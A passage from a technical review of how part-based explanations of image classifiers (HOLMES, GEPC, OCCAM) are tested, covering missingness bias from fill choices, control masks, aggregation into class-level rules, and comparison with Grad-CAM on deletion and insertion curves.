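Shitole and colleagues measured how common this is, using a VGG network and the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. For 80% of the pictures, they found a sufficient set of at most ten of the 49 patches, about a fifth of the area. When they chose patches with Grad-CAM or another heatmap method, they found such a set for only about 50%. They report an average of nearly two non-overlapping sets per picture, but in their breakdown, 79% of pictures have one set and 15% have two, which would make the average about 1.2. Complete redundancy may therefore affect a minority of pictures. When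 two sets could share one patch, the proportion of pictures with only one set fell to 59%.

Seeing several sets also helps people predict what a classifier will do. In a study by Shitole and colleagues, 100 participants saw two versions of a picture with different areas covered and predicted which one the classifier would score higher. Some participants also saw a graph of several sufficient sets that showed how confidence changed as patches disappeared. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the graph raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Accuracy was slightly lower with heatmaps than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant.

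A sufficient set shows what evidence is enough for the classifier, but the classifier may use evidence differently when given the whole picture. Adding evidence can also lower confidence, as in the examples in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) where a few patches gave higher confidence than the whole picture.

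They also found large differences between networks. Using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, they removed patches from each minimal sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the original confidence. VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of the network HOLMES explained, had about 330 such sets per picture. The transformer Swin-T had about 7,270, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, had about 5,360. Average set size doesn't explain the difference, because although larger sets contain more subsets, ConvNeXt-T's minimal sufficient sets were smaller on average than VGG19's. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T seem to lose confidence more gradually than VGG19 as patches are removed.

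The drops HOLMES measured on VGG16 may therefore be larger than those a newer network would show for the same parts. OCCAM's results don't show such a difference, with average drops of 47% for ResNet50 and 50% for the transformer ViT-B/16. But OCCAM often removes whole objects, and a network that still recognizes a horse with its head hidden may lose confidence when the whole horse is removed.

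## What to put in the place of a removed part

A convolutional network slides its filters across a full rectangle of pixels, so every pixel needs a value. A tester who removes a horse's head from a photograph therefore has to fill the space with something. The resulting drop in the classifier's confidence reflects both the missing head and the added patch.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied *missingness bias*, an unwanted change in the output caused by the look of the covering rather than the loss of what it covers.

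### Black squares on ImageNet pictures

The researchers took 10,000 ImageNet pictures, divided each into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and removed more and more of the squares. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed squares black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer of similar size, they could delete the squares and put nothing in their place. This works because a transformer turns each square into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the square's position, and its later layers can process any number of tokens.

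When half the squares were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. These answers make some sense, because a photograph dotted with black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The transformer's answers stayed spread across the classes.

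ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the researchers covered the least important squares first, so the loss of evidence can't be the main cause. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, its new answers had little to do with the original ones, judged by their distance in WordNet. The transformer's new answers were usually related to the original ones, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

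The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a widely used method, masks random combinations of image regions, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses each region's weight as its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and found that the top regions for different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would.

They then removed the top-ranked regions from each picture according to four explanations: the network's own, one from a second copy trained separately, one from the transformer, and a random one. All four removals changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate, so the test couldn't be used to tell ResNet-50's own explanation from a random one. For the transformer with dropped tokens, removing regions according to its own explanation had the largest effect, and removing them according to the random one had little.

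How far this applies to HOLMES is uncertain. The same study found the bias in a version of VGG16, the network that HOLMES explained, and using the pictures' average colour instead of black made little difference. But a HOLMES mask covers about the same area as 33 of these squares and may form a single patch, which looks less like a crossword than scattered squares do. The bias was weaker, though still present, with squares of 56 × 56 pixels.

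Their closest experiment to a part test used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They covered the people in 21,634 pictures and checked whether the networks still predicted the same other objects. ResNet-50's predictions changed more than the transformer's. Some of that change may be real reliance, though, since a network that recognises a tennis racket partly by its player should change its prediction when the player is covered.

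### Later tests

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows pictures in which altering randomly chosen pixels changed the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer, although most of the content was still visible. Altering pixels instead of dropping tokens can therefore disrupt a transformer too. Jain and colleagues had found a milder form of this effect. Black squares disrupted ViT-S less than they disrupted ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did.

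Cohen and colleagues also measured how well each fill distinguishes real explanations from random ones. They altered the 10% to 50% of pixels that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how often the classifier's answer changed. They put the results for each fill on a common scale and calculated the gap between the average score of the explanation methods and the score of a random ranking.

| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
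|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Filling the removed part with the average colour, as HOLMES does, worked worst on all three convolutional networks. On the transformer, it worked about as well as inpainting.

The inpainting row differs from the others in its scoring as well as its fill. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw the classifier's second-choice class into the gap, and they counted only changes of prediction to that class. They also gave less weight to a change that didn't seem to come from the altered region. This stricter scoring may account for some of inpainting's advantage.

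In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared ways to fill in removed patches, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They removed patches in the order given by each explanation and averaged the classifier's confidence over the whole process. A good explanation should rank the important patches first and so give a lower average than a random order.

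| Fill | Random order | Range for six explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346–0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332–0.383 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323–0.388 |
| Patches masked inside the transformer | 0.512 | 0.336–0.417 |

When black replaced the removed parts, every explanation looked about as good as a random order. The averages are close to one third, which a three-class classifier would give if it ignored the scan. When the parts were masked inside the transformer, which has the same purpose as dropping tokens, every explanation clearly beat the random order.

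Black probably did badly here because Poolpol and colleagues set it to a value far below anything in their scans. Using each scan's own darkest value instead separated the explanations almost as well as internal masking did. The study had only 116 test scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them.

Medical classifiers can also lean towards a particular answer when something is missing. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that a transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Masking irrelevant areas changed the label to "healthy", with the tumour still in view. They measure this kind of shift by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer before and after masking:

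$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of unmasked pictures that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after masking. If a classifier labels half the scans healthy and masking raises that to 80%, $D$ is 0.19. But if equal numbers of scans switch in each direction, $D$ is zero, however many switch. $D$ therefore detects a shift towards one class but can miss changes that cancel out.

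### Choosing a fill

Dibitonto and colleagues chose grey, the average colour of ImageNet, to preserve the statistics of natural images. Grey is easy to reproduce, but large areas of uniform grey are rare in photographs. They also worried about the shape of a flat patch. This problem becomes more serious as masks get more accurate, because a grey patch that exactly follows the outline of a horse's head keeps the shape of the head.

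Filling the removed part with noise avoids a flat patch of colour but adds a new texture. When Jain and colleagues gave each covered pixel a random colour, the results were close to those for a black fill.

Blurring a part keeps its colours and rough layout. Blur produced less bias in ResNet-50 than the plain colours did, but the researchers could still roughly tell what completely blurred pictures showed. A blurred head may therefore still help the classifier, and the drop in confidence would then understate how much it relies on the head.

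For GEPC, the error goes the other way, because the blurred surroundings can help the sharp regions reach the 90% mark. *FRInGe* (2026) handles this in its own tests by subtracting the confidence that the classifier has in the fully blurred picture:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c - p_{\text{blur}}}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{blur}}}$$

It also limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier's confidence in "horse" is 0.80 for the original picture, 0.30 for the fully blurred one and 0.72 when only the head is sharp. The head meets GEPC's standard exactly, since 0.72 is 90% of 0.80. The correction subtracts 0.30 from both numbers, so the head scores 0.42/0.50, or 84%, and no longer meets the standard.

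Inpainting avoids both the flat patch and the blurred remains. OCCAM uses LaMa, a model that continues the surroundings into the gap. But an inpainting model can add evidence as well as remove it. If it fills the gap left by a horse's leg with another leg, the drop will be too small, and if it adds a different object, the drop may be too large. Cohen and colleagues stopped inpainting at half the picture because beyond that point Stable Diffusion often added another object. They also had to limit their tests to classes that Stable Diffusion could draw recognisably, which left 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. LaMa doesn't take a text prompt, so it isn't prompted to draw a new object, but its fill is still an estimate of what was behind the part.

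Dropping tokens avoids having to guess what should replace the removed part. It works only for transformers and requires access to the network's internals, which rules it out for VGG16 and OCCAM. It is also coarse. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a region touched, so removing a thin tail would also remove a good deal of the image around it.

There is still no standard replacement for a removed part. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise made for each image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses an average colour in one test and, in another, estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) instead starts from a blurred picture and restores it bit by bit, to keep the pictures closer to natural ones.

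### Changing the classifier instead

Another approach is to train the network on pictures with pieces missing. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a 2018 test of explanation methods, removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and trains a new network on the altered pictures. Several methods did little better on this test than random rankings.

Jain and colleagues adapted the idea by retraining ResNet-50 with half the squares in each picture blacked out. The retrained network changed its answers much less often when squares were missing, and its LIME explanation now clearly beat the random one. Retraining the transformer with dropped tokens hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that the original transformer already handled missing tokens well.

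The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network, which may have learned to use the torso when the head is hidden, even if the original relied on the head alone. A small drop when the head is hidden would then understate how much the original relies on it. This isn't a problem if the original network was trained on incomplete objects, as the FunnyBirds models were.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's output without changing the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits $z$ for a masked picture with $Wz + b$. It chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the unmasked picture. On their medical data, which included text and tables as well as images, this often left less bias than retraining the network or changing its design. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the input removed, because the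 bias depends on that fraction.

MCal would be harder to use on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ contain 1,001,000 numbers, and the researchers warn that the method can overfit when there are many classes. They suggest a simpler version of $W$ for such cases. MCal is also designed to restore the original answer even if the mask hid the evidence for it, so it might conceal some of the reliance that a part test is meant to find.

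### Does a low FID rule out artefacts?

Russo and colleagues argue that the confidence drops OCCAM measures reflect "genuine causal effects" of removing the concepts, not distortions from LaMa's edits. They compared the original pictures with the edited ones using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a common measure of how realistic generated images are, where lower is better. The scores were very low, at 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S.

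To calculate FID, one runs both sets of pictures through a fixed network called Inception and takes its features. With $\mu$ for the average features of a set and $\Sigma$ for their covariances,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID is zero if the features of the original and edited pictures have the same averages and covariances, even if every picture has changed. Suppose there are two pictures and one feature, with values of −1 and 1. If editing swaps these values, both pictures have changed a lot, but the average and spread are the same, so FID is zero.

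FID also uses Inception's features rather than those of the classifier under test, and networks can react very differently to the same edit, as ResNet-50 and ViT-S did to black squares.

OCCAM's own results add to the doubt, because they show that FID can be low even when edits strongly affect the classifiers. On Broden, the edits lowered the classifiers' confidence by about half on average, yet FID was only 0.76. The low FID therefore doesn't rule out that traces of the inpainting caused part of the drop.

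The low scores suggest that the edited pictures, taken together, still resemble photographs, which is a good reason to prefer inpainting to grey. They don't show how much of any particular drop in the classifier's confidence came from removing the concept. A more direct check would be to inpaint an equally large piece of plain background and see whether the confidence changes.

### Covering a region of the same size elsewhere

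The same check works for any fill. The tester moves the part's mask to another place without changing its size or shape, covers that region with the same fill, and runs the classifier again. Ideally, the tester does this at several places on the background and several on the object, then repeats everything with at least one other fill.

Covering a patch of background shows roughly how much the covering itself affects the classifier's output, though the effect will also include the loss of any background evidence the classifier uses. Covering an equally large patch elsewhere on the horse shows whether the head matters more than that other part. This comparison is stricter because the other patch may also hide real evidence, so a difference of zero doesn't mean that the head is unimportant.

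In the following made-up example, the classifier's original confidence in "horse" is 0.80. The percentages are drops in confidence, and each control figure is an average over ten positions.

| Fill | Head covered | Same shape elsewhere on the horse | Same shape on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.16 (80%) | 0.44 (45%) | 0.60 (25%) |
| Blur | 0.28 (65%) | 0.56 (30%) | 0.72 (10%) |
| Inpainting | 0.24 (70%) | 0.56 (30%) | 0.76 (5%) |

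With grey, covering the head causes a drop 80 − 25 = 55 percentage points larger than covering a background patch, and 80 − 45 = 35 points larger than covering another piece of the horse. Blur gives the same differences, and inpainting gives 65 and 40. A careful report would give both ranges, 55 to 65 points relative to the background and 35 to 40 relative to another piece of the horse. All three fills support the conclusion that the head matters.

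The correction can also remove a part from the explanation. In the earlier horse example, covering the tail in grey lowered the confidence by 15%, which is above HOLMES's 10% threshold. If a grey patch of the same size and shape on the background lowers it by 25%, the 15% drop is not evidence that the classifier uses the tail.

Subtracting percentages is only an approximation, because it assumes that the effects of the patch and of losing the part add up. They can't near the limits, since no drop can exceed 100%. Log-odds don't have this ceiling, and they fall by 3.04 for the grey head and 0.98 for the background patch, which leaves 2.06 for the loss of the head.

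HOLMES's masks would make these controls difficult. Each mask covers about 17% of the picture, so if the horse fills 30%, a second mask of that size can't fit on the horse without overlapping the first. Smaller masks that follow the part's outline would leave more room for a control mask.

Dibitonto and colleagues report an average drop of 49% for HOLMES on PASCAL-Part, but they compared HOLMES with the removal of random regions only for the heatmap that merges all the parts. If a grey patch of the same size on the background caused a 10% drop, the parts would account for 39 of the 49 points, but only 19 if the patch caused a 30% drop.

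HOLMES's zebra results give a rough idea of the patch's effect. Even the most damaging part mask in each picture lowered the confidence by only 23% on average. A grey patch of this size can therefore have a fairly small effect on zebra pictures, and the patch alone is unlikely to explain the 95% for Persian cats. Zebras may be a special case, though, because of their stripes. Moving the masks and running VGG16 again would measure the patch's effect for each class, and the code for HOLMES is public.

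Dividing a drop by the size of the mask, as Russo and colleagues did for the text-matching classifiers, does not replace a control that moves the same mask elsewhere in the picture. The division assumes that a patch twice as large causes twice the drop, and it ignores where the patch is. OCCAM already stores the mask and the edited picture for every concept, so a tester could add the missing control by moving each mask and inpainting once more.

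## Summing up many images into statements about a class

If covering the head in one cat photograph lowers the classifier's confidence, the head mattered in that photograph. Someone deciding whether to trust the classifier usually wants a claim about cat pictures in general, such as "this classifier recognises cats by the head". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, calls claims of this kind *class explanations*, as distinct from explanations of a single input or of the whole model. The survey notes that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

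### Averaging the drops

For each class, Dibitonto and colleagues averaged the confidence drop for each part over the class's pictures and picked the five parts with the highest averages. They then counted the classes whose part lists included each part, and how many of those classes had it in their top five. The head, tail and legs were often in the top five for animals, and doors, wheels and windows had the highest impact for vehicles.

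The vehicle result is more informative than the animal result because the lists for cars, vans and trucks have 11 to 13 parts, so most parts fall outside the top five. At least 22 of the animals, including every cat except the tiger, have five parts or fewer, so all their parts make the top five whatever the classifier relies on. For a Persian cat, these are the head, tail, legs, fur and feet.

The 95% drop for Persian cats is the average of the largest drop in each picture. The part whose occlusion causes the largest drop may differ from picture to picture, so the average doesn't establish reliance on the head either.

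An average can also hide how much the pictures vary. Suppose one classifier's confidence falls by 50% whenever the head is covered, while another's falls by 95% in close-ups and 5% in full-body shots. If half the pictures are close-ups, both average 50%, but the second classifier relies heavily on the head only in close-ups. Reporting the share of pictures with a drop above 10% would distinguish them (100% and 50%). Counting pictures where a part is out of view as zeros also lowers the average. If covering a visible tail lowers confidence by 60% but only a third of the pictures show one, the average is 20%.

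*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* suggests how much a class-level summary can lose. Concept bottleneck models usually learn from labels that give every picture of a bird species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote over that species' pictures. These labels matched the annotations of individual pictures on only about 82% of picture-attribute pairs, and on just 84% when the comparison was limited to the annotators' most confident judgements. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes and from attributes that a particular picture doesn't show. But the vote also erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Averaging confidence drops over a class can erase the same differences.

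### From sufficient regions to rules

GEPC can keep some of this variety because it gives several rules for one class. It starts with each picture's minimal sufficient sets, which are groups of regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. Each region already has a part label copied from an annotated picture. GEPC replaces the regions with their labels and drops repeats, so a set with three head regions, two wing regions and one beak region becomes {head, wing, beak}.

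Replacing each region with the name of its part makes the sets comparable across pictures, but loses how much of each part the classifier needed. The classifier may need a small patch of the head in one picture and nearly all of it in another, yet both sets become {head}. The names can also hide that a set is minimal. If three head regions are enough in a picture, and so are one head region and one wing region, the sets become {head} and {head, wing}. The wing then looks unnecessary, although the one head region in the second set is not enough without it.

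Labelling errors also compound across regions. Copied labels are 84.28% accurate on average, so if errors were independent, a set of five regions would have all its labels right only about 43% of the time. The rule may still be correct if a wrongly labelled region's neighbours supply the missing name.

Rathore and Tadepalli then look for a short list of rules that covers as many pictures as possible. Let $S_r$ be the pictures that have rule $r$ among their sufficient sets, and $U$ the pictures not yet covered. Each round adds the rule

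$$r^* = \arg\max_r |S_r \cap U|$$

and removes the pictures it covers from $U$. The search stops when $U$ is empty or the list reaches its maximum length. This is called greedy set cover, because each round takes the largest immediate gain.

Here is a made-up case with six bird pictures:

| Picture | {head, wing, beak} | {head, tail} | {wing, tail} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | |
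| 3 | | Yes | |
| 4 | Yes | | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | | Yes |
| 6 | | | Yes |

GEPC first picks {head, wing, beak} because it covers four pictures and the other rules cover three each. Pictures 3 and 6 then need one more rule each, so the final list has three rules, although {head, tail} and {wing, tail} together would cover all six pictures. Finding the shortest list is NP-hard (no known method does it quickly for every large case), so Rathore and Tadepalli accept a list that may be longer than necessary.

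The choice of list affects what a reader concludes. The greedy list's first rule omits the tail, while both rules in the two-rule list include it. Both lists are accurate for these six pictures, so a rule's position is a poor guide to how much the classifier depends on the parts in that rule.

The percentages need similar care, because Rathore and Tadepalli count each picture only towards the first rule that covers it. If {head, tail} comes second in this example, its percentage is 17% (one picture in six), though it holds for half of the pictures.

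### Coverage on new pictures

Rathore and Tadepalli tested whether the rules hold beyond the pictures they came from by splitting each class 70:30, building the rules from the larger share and measuring coverage on the rest. A held-out picture counts as covered if one of its own sufficient sets translates into a rule on the list. They did this for the bird and car collections and for ImageNet pictures, and checked the results with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different fifth of the pictures each time.

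Coverage appears in charts for selected classes, with no overall figure. For the black-footed albatross, the charts show separate rule lists for ResNet50, DenseNet and VGG19, so a reader can compare which parts suffice for each network.

Rules can also describe how parts are arranged, using "above", "left of" and "adjacent to". In one illustration, {head, body} covers 19% of the pictures, while "head above body" covers 54%. The spatial rule covers more because it can come from any set that includes both parts, such as {head, body} or {head, body, tail}. With ResNet50, the spatial rules covered more pictures than the part rules for birds and cars, but not for ImageNet.

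Most of these rules used "above". This may reflect how birds appear in photographs more than how the classifier works, since a standing bird's head is above its body whichever way it faces, while "left of" reverses when the bird turns around. A spatial rule can therefore have high coverage even if the arrangement of parts doesn't affect the classifier's output, and testing whether it does would require moving the parts.

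GEPC's coverage measures how many pictures of one class satisfy a rule. This also differs from the probability that a picture satisfying the rule belongs to the class. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) instead scores a set of features by the chance that another random input with the same values for those features gets the same label. In its example of a model that approves loans, income is a good explanation if applicants with the same income mostly get the same decision, regardless of age.

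Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation might hold for several classes, so a list of rules can't replace the classifier. In their bird collection, for example, the rule {head, wing, beak} might cover 90% of the albatross pictures and 90% of the gull pictures, because the classifier uses those parts to recognise both. The rule would then show where the classifier finds enough evidence, but not which shape or colour makes the bird an albatross. Measuring how often each class's rules also cover pictures of other classes would show which rules are distinctive.

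### OCCAM's knowledge graph

OCCAM stores the individual measurements and summarizes them only when someone runs a query. Russo and colleagues put the measurements in a knowledge graph with nodes for classes, pictures and concepts. Each removal has its own evidence node, which links a picture to a concept and holds the change in score, the mask and the edited picture. The graph has no direct link recording that a class depends on a concept, so that conclusion has to come from a query.

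For the macaw class, the query groups the removals from all the pictures by concept. For each concept, it returns the number of pictures, the average percentage drop and the average change in score. A language model then writes a report from these figures. A reader who doubts a sentence in the report can check the edited pictures it is based on, which isn't possible with an average alone.

Russo and colleagues also used an automated reasoner to check the graph's consistency, for example that evidence nodes connect only to pictures and concepts. This can catch errors in how the evidence was recorded, but it would not detect a misleading drop in confidence.

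The averages for different concepts may come from different pictures, because OCCAM removes a concept only where the language model proposed it and the segmentation model found it. If "beak" is removed mainly from close-ups and "plumage" from distant shots, comparing their averages also compares close-ups with distant shots. A reader of the macaw report may also mistake the synonyms "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw" for four separate findings.

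To test whether the graph improves the reports, Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same measurements in three forms: plain text, JSON (a structured text format) and the graph. The model wrote reports on five randomly chosen ImageNet-S classes. Four language models and 30 people recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing site rated the reports from 1 to 5.

| Form of the evidence | People | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 235B | Gemma 27B | Average |
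|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 4.78 |
| Plain text | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.31 |
| JSON | 4.33 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.23 |

Every judge preferred the graph, but the average gives the 30 people together the same weight as one language model. The people rated the graph only 0.15 points higher than plain text, compared with 0.47 in the overall average. The language models' scores are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each model gave one whole-number rating per class. In that case, ChatGPT's preference for the graph over plain text is a difference of one point on one class. Russo and colleagues describe the human ratings as a check on the language models, not a formal user study.

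The judges rated how well each report was grounded in a set of images. A report that a classifier relies on a macaw's beak could score well because the pictures show beaks, even if the classifier doesn't use them. The ratings are therefore evidence that the graph helps a language model write reports that fit the pictures, but only weak evidence that the reports describe the classifier correctly.

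### Larger masks remove more evidence

The macaw report ranks "parrot" far above "beak", but a mask for "parrot" covers the whole bird, including the beak. Removing the whole bird must lower confidence at least as much as removing the beak does, unless the rest of the bird is evidence against "macaw". Almost any classifier would therefore show a larger drop for "parrot".

*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) shows the effect in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of photographic composition, such as symmetry. Experts marked the regions that explained each label. Replacing those regions with the average colour lowered the logit by 2.03, compared with 0.38 for random regions of the same area, so the experts' regions mattered more than their size would suggest. Replacing the whole picture caused the largest drop, 4.08, even though that mask doesn't single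 out any region.

When two masks are the same size, the area covered can't explain a difference in how much they reduce accuracy. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) made this comparison with a model that answers questions about pictures. Covering the regions needed for the answer reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 35.9%, while covering equally large regions elsewhere reduced it to 63.5%.

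The macaw query doesn't adjust the drops for mask area. Suppose "parrot" covers 40% of the image and causes a 95% drop, while "beak" covers 1% and causes a 2% drop. Dividing each drop by area gives 2.4 and 2.0 per percentage point, so most of the gap disappears. However, this division favours small parts because no drop can exceed 100%, which limits "parrot" to 2.5 on this scale while "beak" could reach 100.

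HOLMES partly avoids the problem of part size because its masks all have about the same area, but a high rank for "hooves" may then be due to the legs. In GEPC, a large part has more regions, so it has more chances to enter a rule. If a bird picture has 40 regions, with twelve on the wings and one on the beak, a random set of five regions includes at least one wing region 85% of the time and the beak 12.5% of the time. Finding "beak" in many rules is therefore stronger evidence than finding "wing" equally often.

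For the macaw, a better test would remove the whole bird except its beak. In the table, three made-up classifiers use the beak alone, the plumage alone, or either one:

| Evidence the classifier uses | Drop without the beak | Drop without the bird | Drop without the bird except its beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Plumage only | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Either is enough | 0% | 95% | 0% |

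OCCAM's very small drops for "beak" rule out the first classifier but fit both of the others, which the last column tells apart. A tester could get the values in that column from the masks OCCAM already stores, by subtracting the beak's mask from the bird's and inpainting the remaining region. This would leave a beak with no bird around it, so the test would need controls for the effect of such an unusual picture.

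## Comparing part explanations with other attribution methods

Most methods for explaining image classifiers are *attribution methods*, which score each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the class, without naming any object or part. Grad-CAM is one example, and LIME, SHAP and RISE are the usual alternatives for people who, like OCCAM's users, can see only the classifier's output scores.

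LIME fits a linear model to the scores of randomly masked pictures, and SHAP estimates each region's Shapley value. RISE puts many random masks over the picture and gives each pixel the average confidence over the masked pictures that show it:

$$S(i) = \frac{\sum_j f(x \odot m_j)\, m_j(i)}{\sum_j m_j(i)}$$

Here $f(x \odot m_j)$ is the classifier's confidence for the picture under mask $j$, and $m_j(i)$ is 1 if the mask leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 otherwise.

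The made-up classifier has a confidence of 0.9 in "horse" if either the head or the torso is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If the masks show each region half the time, RISE scores the head 0.9 and an irrelevant patch of sky 0.7. For a classifier that needs both parts, RISE scores the head 0.5 and the sky 0.3. RISE therefore assigns importance to interchangeable parts, whereas removing one part at a time does not. But the head scores 0.2 higher than the sky in both cases, so that gap doesn't show whether the classifier needs the head.

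Random masking is also slow. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) estimates that RISE would take about 50 hours on a powerful graphics processor to explain 2,500 pictures, or more than a minute each. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this delay by training a second network to draw a mask for every class in one pass. The training favours small masks that leave enough of the picture visible for the classifier to recognise the object, while the hidden area, shown alone, gives no clear classification.

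LIME, SHAP and RISE leave the user to work out what the important regions show. The case for part explanations is that they name the object parts in those regions, so a fair comparison should check both the regions and the names. Most published comparisons check only the regions.

### Deletion, insertion and preservation curves

A *deletion curve* plots the classifier's confidence against the share of pixels removed, starting with those the heatmap ranks most important. Confidence should fall quickly if the ranking is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. A *preservation curve* usually starts from the full picture and removes the least important pixels first, so a larger area is also better.

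Suppose a horse picture consists of four equal regions, and a heatmap ranks them in the order head, torso, legs, background. The classifier's confidence changes as follows:

| Share of the picture removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Least important first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of

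$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.80}{2} + 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.04 + \frac{0.02}{2}\right) = 0.17$$

The same sum for the second row gives a preservation area of 0.58. A heatmap with the reverse ranking would swap the two figures.

With the same fill, insertion uses the pictures in the second row from right to left, so the area under its curve is also 0.58. Insertion and preservation can therefore differ only if the fill or something else in the procedure differs. Dibitonto and colleagues report different values for the two but don't describe their versions in detail.

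The areas also depend on things other than the heatmap. Halving every confidence in the table would halve the deletion area without improving the ranking. An equally good heatmap gets a smaller deletion area for a small object than for a large one, because removing a few pixels hides the small object. Missingness bias also affects all three curves, because they all need a fill for the missing pixels.

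### HOLMES against Grad-CAM

HOLMES produces one heatmap per part, while Grad-CAM produces one for the whole class. To compare them, Dibitonto and colleagues add the part heatmaps $L^p$ together into a *merged heatmap*, with each part's share of the total confidence drop as its weight:

$$G = \sum_p z_p L^p, \qquad z_p = \frac{s_p}{\sum_q s_q}$$

In the horse example, the drops for head, torso, leg and tail were 80%, 40%, 5% and 15%, so the weights are 0.57, 0.29, 0.04 and 0.11. A pixel with a value of 0.9 in the "head" heatmap and zero in the others gets 0.51 in the merged heatmap. A fence post pixel with a value of 0.9 in the "leg" heatmap gets only 0.03. Merging hides the mistake in the "leg" heatmap because covering the leg made little difference.

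The merged heatmap also includes parts that HOLMES leaves out of its explanations. In the example, the leg and tail make up 14% of the weight, although HOLMES excluded the leg because its drop was too small and the tail because its detector was too unreliable.

The merged heatmap scored almost the same as Grad-CAM:

| Pictures | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Preservation (higher is better) |
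|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | HOLMES | **0.050** | 0.487 | **0.392** |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.052 | **0.505** | 0.381 |
| ImageNet | HOLMES | 0.112 | 0.660 | 0.538 |
| | Grad-CAM | **0.111** | **0.684** | **0.539** |

Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion for both collections, and HOLMES did slightly better on the other two measures for PASCAL-Part. Scores varied far more between pictures than between methods. On PASCAL-Part, for instance, HOLMES's insertion areas had a standard deviation of 0.27, while the two methods' averages differed by 0.018.

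Dibitonto and colleagues also compared HOLMES with a random baseline, which divides the picture into small regions of similar pixels and erases them in random order. This takes account of the object's size, because a small object lowers the deletion area less for random erasure than for a good heatmap. HOLMES's deletion area was on average 0.58 times the random one, and its insertion area was 1.77 times as large. The paper's text labels both figures "insertion", but the lower one must be deletion. The baseline is easy to beat, because a heatmap that highlights the horse without distinguishing its head from its tail would still do much better than erasing random regions of the picture.

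I'd have expected HOLMES and Grad-CAM to score about the same, because they build their heatmaps from the same 512 channels of VGG16. Without the step that sets negative values to zero, the merged heatmap would be

$$G = \sum_k \Big(\sum_p z_p\, \alpha_k^p\Big) A^k$$

which is a Grad-CAM heatmap with different channel weights. HOLMES also had some help. Its weights come from covering regions and running the classifier again, much as the curves do, and the researchers had used such measures to choose the cut-off for the masks.

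The result does show that splitting the evidence into parts and then summing them loses little information about where the evidence is. This is useful to know because a much worse heatmap would make the part names less attractive.

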